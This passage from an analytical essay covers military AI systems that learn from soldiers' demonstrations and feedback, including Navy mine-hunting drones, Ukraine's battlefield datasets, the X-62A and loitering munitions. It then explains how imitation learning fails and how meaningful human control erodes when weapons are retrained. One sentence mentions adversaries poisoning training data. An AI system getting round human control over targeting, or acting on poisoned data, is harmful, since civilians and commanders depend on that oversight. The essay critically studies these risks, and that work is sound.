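A drone that searches the seabed for mines, for example, stores sonar images, and a person or a program picks out the ones worth keeping. A person labels each image by marking an object and naming it, such as "mine", "fish trap" or "rock". Engineers add the labelled images to the old ones, train a new version of the recognition software and test it on images they kept out of the training. If the new version does better, someone with authority approves it and technicians copy it to the drones. Operators then look out for mistakes, which supply material for the next round of training.

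The people who label training images influence the software well before anyone approves it. A labeller who mistakes a fish trap for a mine teaches that mistake to the whole fleet. If the same labeller also marked the test images, the test may score the mistake as correct.

The U.S. Navy's Project AMMO uses a feedback loop between sailors and underwater drones. gCaptain reports that software on the drones now does most of the work of telling fish traps from explosives, and that sailors review the images it sends them. If the Navy uses the sailors' judgments as training labels, the sailors are teaching the software as well as operating the drones. According to ExecutiveBiz, developers including Northrop Grumman and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory make the recognition models, while five smaller companies supply tools for training and monitoring them.

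The contracts are better documented than the software's performance. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) covered an award to one of the five, Domino Data Lab, and a year later the Navy gave the company a contract worth up to $99.7 million. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026) describes software that lets the Navy see how well its models perform in the field, find failures and send out corrections. Updating a model to recognise a new mine used to take up to six months, and Domino says it now takes days. Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* claims that the company cut retraining from 12 months to six days, and loading the result onto drones from six months to six days. The Navy did not immediately comment to Military Times. If the six days of retraining include labelling and testing, they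 leave little time for anyone to examine a new version.

As a first use, mine-hunting leaves room to correct mistakes, because a sailor can look again at a doubtful object before anyone acts on it. But gCaptain reports that the Navy is also exploring the technology for identifying enemy ships and planes, and the same feedback from operators would then help it find targets.

A similar arrangement may soon reach warships. In October 2026, the American software company Applied Intuition announced a contract for a system that combines camera and infrared images on five destroyers and warns the crew about vessels on dangerous courses. Nexithon Technologies' *The Navy Bought Data Plumbing, Not Robots* (2026) reports that the system will send selected clips ashore for retraining. The installation date is not public, so the system's use is not yet confirmed.

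American buyers of such systems are less enthusiastic than the sellers. SOFWERX's *Computer Vision (CV) Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems* (2025), a request for developers' help, warned that computer vision "rarely performs as intended" and either misses objects or misclassifies them. It also listed difficulties with two steps in the loop, obtaining training data and sending new models to machines over the air. SOFWERX had reason to stress these problems because it was seeking help, but it made the request three years after Project AMMO began.

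### Ukraine's combat footage

Ukraine uses data from its military to train software for weapons. Its defence ministry runs Avengers Labs, a platform where companies train their software on images from the war. According to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the platform holds five million labelled frames showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Most come from DELTA, the military's combat information system, and the ministry keeps adding more.

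The soldiers who supply these images teach less directly than the sergeant with the 12 robots. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the images came from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. The pilots' flights determine which places and angles appear in the images, but someone else may decide which objects to label as targets.

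The choice of frames matters because people can label only a small part of what drones record. At 30 frames a second, five million frames would fill about 46 hours of video. Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*, reports that more than 500,000 hours of drone footage were added to a dataset for NATO and Ukrainian users.

The ministry says its own detection system, trained on the Avengers images, processes more than 100,000 video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. It does not say how it counted the targets the system missed, or how often the system flags something harmless. Without the false alarm rate, the 70% figure is little help in judging whether an operator can trust a flag, because software that flagged every vehicle would find every enemy vehicle.

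Two common uses of models trained on this data differ in who selects the target. In one, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch of the flight. In the other, a machine enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". If that logic allows it to attack without an operator's approval, the machine is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The ministry does not say how often, if ever, Ukrainian units use machines this way.

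The ministry controls who may train a model. Companies need a licence under rules the Ukrainian cabinet adopted in March 2026, and their owners and managers must have no ties to Russia. The published information covers how data gets from the battlefield to the training platform, but mostly not how trained models get back to the drones. The ministry does not explain who approves a finished model for a particular drone, who tests it, or how often drones in the field receive a new one.

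A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, focuses on shooting down drones. Its data is built from material that service members collected, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. The ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports that more than 100 companies have gained access and that new interceptors already destroy Shahed attack drones autonomously. Here, too, the evidence consists of the ministry's own statements. An interceptor's targets are also easier to identify than vehicles on the ground, because few civilian objects fly like a Shahed.

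Soldiers in one country may soon operate systems that soldiers in another helped to train. Britain signed an agreement on access to Avengers Labs in August 2026 (UK government, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*). A British defence source told Janes (2026) that the country was considering using the data for decision support and target identification. Up to 12 British companies may train models there, but the data must stay inside Ukraine's protected system (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). A British tester who later finds a strange error may therefore need Ukraine's help to trace it to the frames that caused it.

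### The X-62A test aircraft

When engineers work beside the machine, they can change its software within a day. The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the U.S. Air Force uses to test software for future uncrewed aircraft. In December 2022, two different AI systems flew it less than two hours apart, according to Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using*. Chris Cotting, research director at the school that owns the aircraft, said that if he wanted to change something, he could walk out to the jet and change it. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The work led to mock dogfights against F-16s with human pilots.

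These figures show rapid change but not much learning from operators. The Air Force Research Laboratory explains that its team trained the AI in simulation, flew it, updated it from flight data and could fly it again within hours. No pilot had to demonstrate a manoeuvre. A count of changed lines also combines code that engineers wrote with anything the software learned. The more detailed accounts place the changes between flights, although Hatch and Kozaitis, in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, credit the aircraft with developing flying capabilities "in real-time using machine learning", which sounds like in-situ learning.

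The X-62A has two safeguards that do not depend on what the latest version of the AI has learned. A specially trained pilot in the back seat can switch the AI off and fly the jet normally. Separate software hands control back to the ordinary flight system if the aircraft breaks limits the team set beforehand. Kohler reports that the pilots never needed to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

But those flights took place in favorable conditions. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a careful build-up through simulation before each live flight, but says the aircraft did not face real-world sensor problems, uncooperative enemies or missions other than air combat. Engineers have since begun fitting live sensors, according to Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*.

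### Retraining in flight

The AUKUS trial came closer to in-situ learning. On 28 April 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States, the three members of the AUKUS security partnership, tested surveillance drones together at Upavon in southern England. In *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023), the Australian Department of Defence calls the "live retraining at the edge of models in flight" a world first. "At the edge" means on or near the drone, instead of in a distant data centre.

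Forces News' *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023), citing the British defence ministry, reports that the retraining improved the drones' recognition of known targets and added new ones. Suppose a drone learns to recognise a second kind of tank during a flight. If it were armed and allowed to attack whatever it recognised, it would have altered its own targeting mid-mission.

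But the mission was surveillance. The Australian department did not say whether a drone retrained itself or received a new model from the ground, who supplied the new examples, or whether anyone checked the result before the drone used it. If a person on the ground tested each model before sending it up, that person could have rejected it even while the drone was flying. After a follow-up trial in 2024, Britain's defence laboratory said that the technology would go onto national platforms once proven, according to Janes' *AUKUS partners conduct AI-enabled UAV trials*.

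The Army's road-following robots also changed during use, but they were unarmed research machines. The U.S. Navy has asked companies for "adaptive" target recognition for undersea vehicles because existing software does worse in difficult surroundings (Navy SBIR, *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*). The request is evidence of the Navy's interest, but it doesn't show that a working system exists.

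### The V2U and the Kargu-2

Many drones with AI guidance attack only what an operator has picked. For example, the makers of Russia's Tyuvik drone say operators choose the target and the drone then strikes it by itself, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Such a drone can keep using the policy it was delivered with, without learning from its operators.

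Outsiders can verify little about two drones that may go further. Ukrainian military intelligence says that Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, can search for and select targets by itself. The Ukrainians have recovered V2Us, which gives the claim some physical support. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that the drone carries a processor suited to AI and a 128-gigabyte drive of stored images, which it can compare with its camera's view. But Ukrainian intelligence said only that the V2U "presumably" navigates by comparing images this way, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

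The V2U's parts show what software the drone could run, but they don't show how well that software works. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that software can recognise a howitzer fairly easily because little else looks like one, but that both armies rely heavily on civilian vehicles for transport. A V2U that finds only armour could contain the same parts as one that attacks any van near the front.

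The V2U's makers appear to change its behaviour after delivery, perhaps by loading new software between flights. According to Long War Journal, the Ukrainian specialist Serhii Beskrestnov reports that the Russians have started training it to dodge interceptor drones. Nobody outside Russia has shown whether this training uses recordings from Russian operators.

An older argument concerns the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, which is a drone that circles until it has a target and then attacks it with the explosive it carries. A UN panel reported in 2021 that combat drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down convoys and retreating soldiers during fighting in Libya the year before. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage.

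The wording does not establish that a machine chose to attack people, though many readers took this as the first known case. The "or" leaves unclear which weapons hit which targets, and a drone programmed to attack without a link to its operator may still have had one at the time.

The Turkish side denied that the drone attacks by itself. The head of STM, the drone's manufacturer, said an operator has to press a button, according to EurAsian Times. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, the Turkish official İsmail Demir said Turkish forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. Both had an interest in saying so, and having a procedure doesn't show what happened on a particular flight.

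The panel had little direct evidence either. According to Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, its investigators worked mostly from a distance because of the fighting and the pandemic, and relied on testimony and social media. Without a recording of the drones' radio traffic, it is hard to see how they could have established that no operator was in control. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* argues that witnesses on the ground could not have settled the question, because an autonomous drone looks the same as any other.

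Learning would be even harder to detect from outside. A radio recording might show whether an operator gave the order, but showing that a drone had changed its targeting since its last flight would take copies of its software from before and after the change.

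## How can taught behaviour go wrong?

A robot can match its teacher almost perfectly on the recorded runs and still fail when it works alone, because the recordings leave out any reasons the teacher didn't give and situations the teacher never met. Researchers have measured several of the resulting failures in games, simulators and unarmed robots. Conclusions about weapons are mostly inferences from those experiments.

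### Small mistakes that grow

Behavioural cloning, which copies a driver's commands, is prone to compounding error. If a robot drifts half a metre from the hedge, it sees a view that was not in any of the sergeant's runs. Its next command is then more likely to be wrong and may take it further off course.

The roboticists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad it can get. In their analysis a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. The copy disagrees with its teacher on an average fraction ε of steps, measured in the situations that the teacher reached. Its total cost can then exceed the teacher's by up to

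εT²

If ε = 0.001 and T = 200, which is 40 seconds of driving at five commands a second, a robot whose mistakes had no after-effects would average 0.2 mistakes per run. The bound allows 0.001 × 200² = 40. Because ε is an average over all steps, the errors could all fall on the first step, which would then go wrong on one run in five. If the robot never recovered, each of those runs would contain 200 mistakes, giving an average of 40 across all runs. This is the worst case, but real examples can reach the same order of magnitude. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula for a program that predicts a sequence from its own previous answers. With the same figures, it gives about 18 mistakes.

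Their paper also introduced the standard remedy, DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. A person drives first, and the software trains a policy. Then the robot drives, and for each situation it gets into, the person records what they would have done there. The software adds these answers to all the earlier data and retrains, and the cycle repeats. The bound on the extra cost becomes

uTε + a constant

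For the same figures, the first term is 0.2u, where u is a recovery factor, the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. If a wrong turn adds at most five steps, the term is 1, but if it can put the robot in a river, u may be 200 and the term is back at 40. The two bounds also use different error rates, because DAgger's ε covers the situations that the robot itself reaches. The guarantee also assumes many rounds of training, roughly proportional to u times T, with a teacher present for each.

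Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart could fall off the track. A copy trained only on a human expert's laps kept falling, and more laps didn't help because they were very similar and contained few examples of how to recover. With DAgger, which added a lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds. In a second game, the plain copy often got stuck against obstacles. Its teacher, a planning program, always jumped from a distance, so the copy had no examples of obstacles close up.

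DAgger has to let the robot make mistakes, which is harmless in a game but very dangerous on a mined road. A soldier who takes the controls early, as in the Army's field corrections, prevents damage but also keeps the robot out of the situations it most needs to learn to handle.

Theorists have since revised this analysis twice. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that plain copying can avoid the T² growth. With a different training formula, the extra error grows only in proportion to T, provided that the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation and that the software can represent the teacher's behaviour exactly. Twenty terrain weights will rarely be enough to represent a sergeant's behaviour exactly.

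The second revision was less encouraging for robots, whose steering angles and speeds vary continuously, unlike the buttons in a game. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that with continuous commands the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances normally die away. At 5% growth per step, a deviation of a tenth of a millimetre would reach 1.7 metres after 200 steps. The proof concerns specially constructed cases and simple, smooth policies, so an ordinary robot won't necessarily behave this way. But in systems where disturbances do not die away, Simchowitz and colleagues found cases that no method can handle from ordinary demonstrations alone.

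Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analysed two remedies that need no repeated correction. In action chunking, the policy issues a chunk of several commands, and the robot carries them all out before the policy receives new observations. This works where disturbances die away by themselves. Elsewhere, software can add small random disturbances to the teacher's commands during the demonstration, so that the recordings include recoveries. Adding enough of this noise did about as well as methods like DAgger on a simulated running robot, and was more reliable on a simulated humanoid. However, a robot halfway through a chunk doesn't react to a person who steps in front of it unless some other system stops it, and a teacher needs plenty of empty space to drive safely with random disturbances.

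Compounding error mainly affects the robot's movement, because missing one truck does not make it miss the next. But a robot that has strayed from its hedge sees vehicles from unfamiliar angles, so it may also flag them less accurately.

### Runs that fit more than one goal

Suppose every vehicle the sergeant marked in the 20 runs was a military truck, was green and stood on a road, and the unmarked vehicles had none of these features. The training software can choose among seven simple rules that fit the recordings perfectly, each requiring one, two or all three of the features. Three of these rules would also flag a green tractor on a road.

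Another 20 runs in the same area might not settle the matter, but a single run past such a tractor would rule out those three if the sergeant left it unmarked. Counterexamples are the easiest way to resolve ambiguity, but somebody has to think of them. The difference between a tractor and a military truck is so obvious to the sergeant that there seems to be nothing to teach.

A robot can look for the gaps by asking about cases where the surviving rules disagree, but it can only ask about things it represents. If its map contains no schools, it will never ask whether the school was the reason for a missing mark.

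Some training methods also handle ambiguity better than others. Wigness and colleagues chose a method based on a principle called maximum entropy partly for this reason. It matches the driver's use of road and grass without adding preferences that the drives don't support. But it cannot recover a reason that the drives never revealed, and the reason may matter most in a decision about force.

### Copying the wrong cue

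*Causal confusion* occurs when a robot relies on something that merely accompanies the right action. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on teaching robots from camera images, gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup is always next to a bowl. The robot may find the cup by looking for the bowl, in which case it succeeds in every training run but fails when someone moves the bowl.

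Sometimes the misleading cue is a consequence of the action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a program that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking and the light almost always occur together in the recordings, so the program can learn to brake when the light is on. If it does, it won't brake for a pedestrian when driving alone, because the light stays off until the program brakes.

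The brake light is an illustration, but the same paper reports supporting measurements from a driving simulation. Researchers trained two versions of a program, one of which was also given the car's recent path. That version predicted recorded human driving better, scoring 0.834 against 0.989 on a measure where lower is better, so a comparison using only recordings would have favoured it. But it drove worse in the simulation, where it covered about half the distance, needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so that difference is the least certain.

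A likely explanation is that drivers usually continue what they were doing a moment ago, so a program given the recent past can score well by repeating the last command. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this as a widespread form of causal confusion. The equivalent for the 12 robots would be to keep following a hedge because they were following it a second ago, even past the point where the sergeant would have turned off.

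de Haan and colleagues proposed to train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, and then to find the subset that works. The software can ask the teacher about the situations in which the subsets disagree most, or it can let the candidates drive and compare the results. They report needing far fewer questions than DAgger. The 2020 copycat paper objects that they had tested the method in simplified settings with the misleading cue deliberately added. Letting candidates drive would also be out of the question for an armed machine anywhere but on a test range.

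A more recent idea is to record where the teacher looks. *GABRIL* (2025) uses a person's gaze during training to steer the network away from irrelevant parts of the image. Gaze shows what the teacher attended to, but not why. A soldier looking at a truck may be reading its markings or checking who is standing beside it.

The same confusion can arise when robots learn from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours instead of from demonstrations. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which this happened on three robot tasks, even with many comparisons.

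Very large training collections have not removed this problem. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on a collection of over a million robot recordings. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a can of coke, a task from a different part of the collection. In a second test, the researchers retrained a vision-language-action model on two instructions, each filmed from a different camera position. When they gave it the second instruction with the camera in the first instruction's position, it carried out the first instruction. The model had learned to go by the camera's position and ignored the words. If an operator gives such a robot a new order in a familiar place, it might repeat the old behaviour.

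### Teachers who differ or stop too early

A robot can learn bad behaviour from two competent teachers. If one soldier always steers 30 degrees left to avoid a tree and another always steers 30 degrees right, the single command with the smallest squared difference from both is zero, which steers the robot into the tree. Engineers now often use policies that can represent several options, such as diffusion models, which produce commands by a partly random process. These would usually pick left or right, but they would also preserve a careless teacher's option alongside a careful one's.

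Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, measured how well beginners teach. In their first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics guided a small robot arm by hand through a maze. The arm had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting area, and the researchers tested it from 140 points. Without feedback, only seven of the 30 taught it reasonably well. Most gave too few demonstrations because they thought the robot had learned more than it had. When the participants could see on a screen which starting points would succeed, all of them taught the arm to reach the goal from nearly every point.

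In the second experiment, 36 workers at a plant nursery taught a larger robot to remove plants from a tray of 100. The researchers divided them into four groups and scored each on efficiency, the share of plants the robot could handle divided by the number of demonstrations.

| What the teacher saw during teaching | Average efficiency | Demonstrations that added little | Plants the robot still could not handle |
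|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 54 | 499 |
| The robot repeating the last lesson | 13.9% | 51 | 619 |
| Attempts on plants the teacher chose | 15.3% | 39 | 485 |
| Attempts on five plants chosen by the researchers | 23.5% | 6 | 827 |

Sena and Howard describe the gain in the last row as about 169%, but the increase is nearly 70%, since 23.5% is about 1.7 times the average of the other three. The last column, which adds up the gaps left by everyone in a group, is more troubling because the most efficient group left the most. These teachers wasted few demonstrations, but they stopped too soon or ran out of time, since watching five attempts after every lesson was slow. Efficiency suits a nursery that wants to save labour, but the gaps matter more for a robot that flags vehicles.

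The groups did not generally improve over three sessions, so practice alone did not reliably help. Workers who chose their own tests did little better than those who saw nothing, so an army could not simply tell its sergeants to check their own robots. Somebody else would have to choose the test cases. For a plant tray, those are the four corners and the middle, but nobody knows what the equivalent cases are for a battlefield.

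### New lessons that overwrite old ones

A policy stores all its lessons in the same numbers, so a new lesson can damage an old one. Engineers call this forgetting, or *catastrophic forgetting* when the loss is severe. In the earlier road and grass example, the robot had a 93% probability of taking the road after one lesson. Suppose the sergeant now drives across the grass once to avoid a mine on the road, and the software adjusts the weights in the same way using only the new drive. The sergeant meant to teach an exception, but the robot's probability of taking the road falls below 10%.

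The usual remedy is to keep the old examples and train on everything together, as the Army's online version of inverse optimal control does. In the example, however, training on both drives would not help, because the robot would take the road half the time. The robot needs a separate feature for suspected mines before it can learn both lessons. The remedy also requires access to the old examples. Ukraine's battlefield images must stay inside its protected system, so a British company that later retrained its model at home could not include them.

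Another remedy is to store what the robot learns from each lesson separately. APPLD keeps separate settings for corridors and open space, so retuning one set does not change the other. A large vision-language-action model has no such partitions unless its engineers build them. Freezing most of its parameters during a new lesson protects old skills, but the model learns less.

Forgetting can go unnoticed because people tend to test the skill they have just taught. A unit that has spent a week teaching its robots to avoid mines will check that they do, but may not check that they still stay out of view.

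### A unit's habits copied as skill

The mathematics of imitation compares a robot's behaviour with its teacher's, not with what the law requires. In Ross and Bagnell's bound, the robot's cost is at most the teacher's cost plus an extra cost from imperfect copying. Foster and colleagues point out that the teacher can be any policy, good or bad. A robot that copies its teacher perfectly therefore has no extra cost, even though it repeats all of the teacher's faults.

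A patrol might be required to look twice at each vehicle before marking it, but after some quiet weeks the soldiers look only once. The recordings would show quick, confident marks, and training would push the robot to copy them rather than wait for a second look. It would be worse if a unit treated every motorcyclist near the front as a fighter, which breaks the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. A robot trained on that unit's recordings would flag motorcyclists as readily as tanks. DAgger would reinforce such habits, because each round of corrections would bring the robot back to them whenever it strayed.

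People outside the unit can review the runs and remove bad ones before training. But they can only see in a recording that a soldier marked a motorcyclist, not whether the soldier had seen a rifle. Mixing in runs from other units dilutes a habit local to one unit, but not one the whole army shares. Engineers can also write limits that training can't change, like the software that takes control of the X-62A aircraft from the AI when it breaks preset flight limits. This works well for speeds and boundaries, but nobody can write "do not attack civilians" this way, because the machine would first have to recognise a civilian, using the judgement that the bad habit corrupted.

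### Behaviour carried to another theatre

A taught behaviour can also become wrong when the robot's surroundings change. Wigness and colleagues, writing about unarmed robots in disaster areas, note that a hurricane may leave a road covered in mud or sand, making earlier lessons about roads irrelevant or even dangerous.

For weapons, a change in who uses a vehicle could matter more than a change in the scenery. Suppose robots learn to flag pickup trucks in a region where fighters drive 80% of them, and the army then moves the robots to farming country, where fighters drive 2%. If the robots flag every pickup in both places, the share of correct flags drops from 80% to 2%, even though the software and image quality are the same.

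Pooling recordings from many theatres seems an obvious remedy, but it can create new shortcuts. Xing and colleagues worked out how closely the background and the task go together when two collections have no backgrounds or tasks in common. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each reveals the other), the link is

4 / (4 + C)

where C adds up the variety, measured as entropy, of the backgrounds and tasks within each collection. Say one unit has filmed only tanks in a desert and another only trucks in a forest. C is zero and the link is 1, so a policy could learn to report a tank whenever it sees sand. If each unit had filmed eight kinds of background and eight kinds of vehicle in every combination, equally often, C would be 12 and the link would fall to 0.25. Overlap between the collections weakens it further. The practical advice is for each unit to vary what it films, and for different units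 to film some of the same things. Units at war film what they happen to meet.

When new recordings are impractical, engineers can alter existing ones. Xing and colleagues found that carefully chosen alterations also reduced shortcuts, in simulation and on a real robot, but engineers must know which features are irrelevant before they can alter them. Another option is to give the robot new lessons in the local area, and the Army's navigation robots needed only a few. A robot can also fall back on default settings in unfamiliar surroundings, as APPLI does, but it can't tell from camera images that farmers now own the pickups, so somebody who knows the region has to tell the unit.

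### One lesson on 12 robots

Suppose the sergeant's policy learned one of the three rules that flag green tractors on roads. A robot that meets such a tractor once every ten days will raise one false flag in that time. If the unit copies the policy to 12 robots, its soldiers will get more than one false flag a day.

Copying also removes a safeguard that the soldiers may think they still have. If 12 sergeants had each taught a robot separately, and each robot had an independent one-in-ten chance of mistaking the tractor for a target, any two robots would both be wrong only one time in 100. But two copies of one policy that see the tractor from similar angles will nearly always make the same mistake. An operator who asks a second robot to confirm the flag therefore learns almost nothing, even though the robots' agreement looks like strong evidence.

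An adversary who can influence what the robots record, or get at the stored recordings, may also corrupt the training data on purpose.

The usual precaution is to install an update on one robot first, keep the old version on the others and be ready to restore it on the first. This catches common faults quickly. It would probably miss the fault involving the tractor, because a robot that meets a tractor once every ten days on average has roughly a three-in-four chance of meeting none in a three-day trial. A longer trial finds more faults, but the other 11 robots wait longer for the fix.

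Fleets can spread corrections as fast as errors if operators reject bad flags and engineers train the next version on those rejections. But operators sometimes trust a machine too much. If they approve the flags on tractors, and the training software counts each approval as a new mark, the next version will flag tractors with more confidence than the sergeant's did. To break this feedback loop, someone who hasn't seen the robots' flags would have to label at least some of the images.

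## What does meaningful human control require when the machine keeps changing?

The soldier operating the seventh of the 12 robots can accept or refuse each vehicle it flags. If the robot carried a weapon, this would look like the simplest form of human control. But the sergeant's update changed which vehicles appear on the soldier's screen, and the soldier may not know that. The main accounts of meaningful human control concern weapons, and most assume that a weapon's behaviour doesn't change during use. They disagree about who should exercise control and when, so a weapon that keeps learning causes different problems for each account.

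### Control over individual attacks

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on legal weapons reviews. In 2013 the group called for such control over every individual attack. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar at the U.S. Naval War College, sets out the three parts of this demand in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The people who plan and carry out an attack must have enough information, including why a particular object was suggested as a target. An operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must answer for the result.

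Learning doesn't change the positive action, because the soldier presses the same button before and after an update. Keeping the soldier's information current is harder. A soldier who learns in training that a missile homes in on hot engines can rely on this for as long as the missile stays in service. But if the sergeant's runs have taught a robot to flag green vehicles on roads, a soldier trained on the previous version will be wrong about why it flags a vehicle, and nothing on the screen will show the mistake.

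Trabucco doubts that the three parts amount to a distinct standard. She argues that the law of armed conflict already obliges commanders to gather information about a target, that approving each attack gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful, and that accountability afterwards has no effect on how the weapon performs. Her argument about information is weaker for a weapon that learns. Commanders can largely meet the legal duty for a fixed weapon by reading its manual, but someone has to rewrite a learning weapon's manual after every update.

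Wood (2026) objects that requiring control over individual attacks would amount to a ban. Such a requirement would rule out missile defenses that fire too fast for anyone to approve each shot, and perhaps even ordinary weapons that scatter explosives over an area. He adds that an "attack" in international law can be a larger operation with many strikes.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed the idea of meaningful human control in 2016. According to Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, they want a human legal judgement before each attack because people far from the fighting know too little about the place and the moment. Being close to the fighting is not enough when soldiers have taught the robot, because a soldier in the village knows who lives there but may know less than anyone about what the sergeant taught it.

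### Reasons and understanding

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an account of meaningful human control that doesn't depend on when somebody presses a button. It has two conditions, which Wood quotes. Under the tracking condition, a system must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. These reasons can include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to a proper moral understanding in at least one person.

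Demonstration could help satisfy the tracking condition because it lets the sergeant pass on judgements that no programmer could write down. But the recordings leave out the sergeant's reasons, so a robot that ignores the truck beside the school may not be responding to the school at all. Testers could check by showing it trucks near other schools. Even if it passed, they would have to repeat the test for each version, because a later lesson could overwrite what it had learned.

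The tracing condition is hard to meet because no one person understands enough. The sergeant knows what the runs were meant to teach, the technician knows how the software used them, and the soldier knows the village. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow several people to share the understanding. But three people who never speak to each other don't share an understanding, so the soldier would have to learn what the sergeant intended and what the technician's test results were.

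Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition, because they can't follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to everything that matters morally around them. Wood replies that international law does not require weapons to do this. He gives the example of an office thermostat set to 72°F on a day when a colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting. The thermostat has no information about the colleague, and its owner may forget to turn it up. In Wood's view, the owner still controls it, because people who use a tool negligently have not lost control of it.

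He then imagines a thermostat that uses machine learning to get better at detecting how warm its owner feels, and counts this as controlled too. Yet he excludes weapons that can learn in the field from his argument. Both positions may be defensible if control depends on what the machine learns. The thermostat gets better at measuring one quantity, but its goal is still the one its owner set. A weapon that learned to recognise tanks through fog would also keep its goal, whereas one that learned to attack a new kind of vehicle would have changed it.

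### A scale of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) argue in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that no single level of control suits every weapon. They start from three roles that a person must always keep: catching the weapon's errors, being someone a court could hold criminally responsible, and ensuring that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives. They then describe five levels of control, adapted from a list by the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

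| Level, from most human control to least | What it would mean for the 12 robots, if armed |
|---|---|
| A person selects the targets and starts every attack | The soldier searches the scene and picks a vehicle without using flags |
| A program suggests several targets and a person chooses | The robot lists five vehicles and the soldier picks one |
| A program selects a target and a person must approve it | The robot picks one vehicle and the soldier accepts or refuses |
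| A program selects and attacks while a person supervises | The robot attacks unless the soldier stops it |
| A program selects and attacks without further involvement | The robot attacks within limits set before the mission |

Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow only the top two levels of human control by default. States could agree on exceptions based on what a weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Learned decision-making can make a weapon less predictable, so they treat it as a reason to stay at those two levels.

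On this scale, a robot that offers the soldier a list of vehicles would meet the default, while a robot that presents one vehicle for approval would need an exception. A list gives the soldier more to think about, but after a bad update all five vehicles on it may be tractors, and choosing carefully among them won't help. The top level is the only one where the soldier's selection doesn't depend on what the robot has learned to flag.

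Amoroso and Tamburrini also use a test of control from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. Under this test, a commander controls an outcome if some order would produce it in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur without that order. They point out that commanders in a cluttered battle often can't tell whether the situation is similar enough. This is even harder when the robots learn. If the robots receive an update on Wednesday, an order that led them to spare a tractor on Monday may lead them to destroy it on Friday, even if the village, the weather and the enemy are the same.

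The exceptions could go out of date in the same way. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept mere supervision for a purely defensive weapon that shoots down shells and missiles and does not target people. If that weapon could learn new targets, it might stop qualifying for the exception without anyone noticing. States would have to grant the exception separately for each version, or ensure that learning cannot change the features that justified it.

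Trabucco's complaint about lost speed applies to the top levels as well. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider slower attacks partly a benefit, because they keep the pace of fighting within what people can follow. They also argue that machines and people make different kinds of mistakes. In tests, image software has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a person would easily notice. So a soldier's check could help even when a weapon makes fewer errors than soldiers do.

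### Limits set before activation

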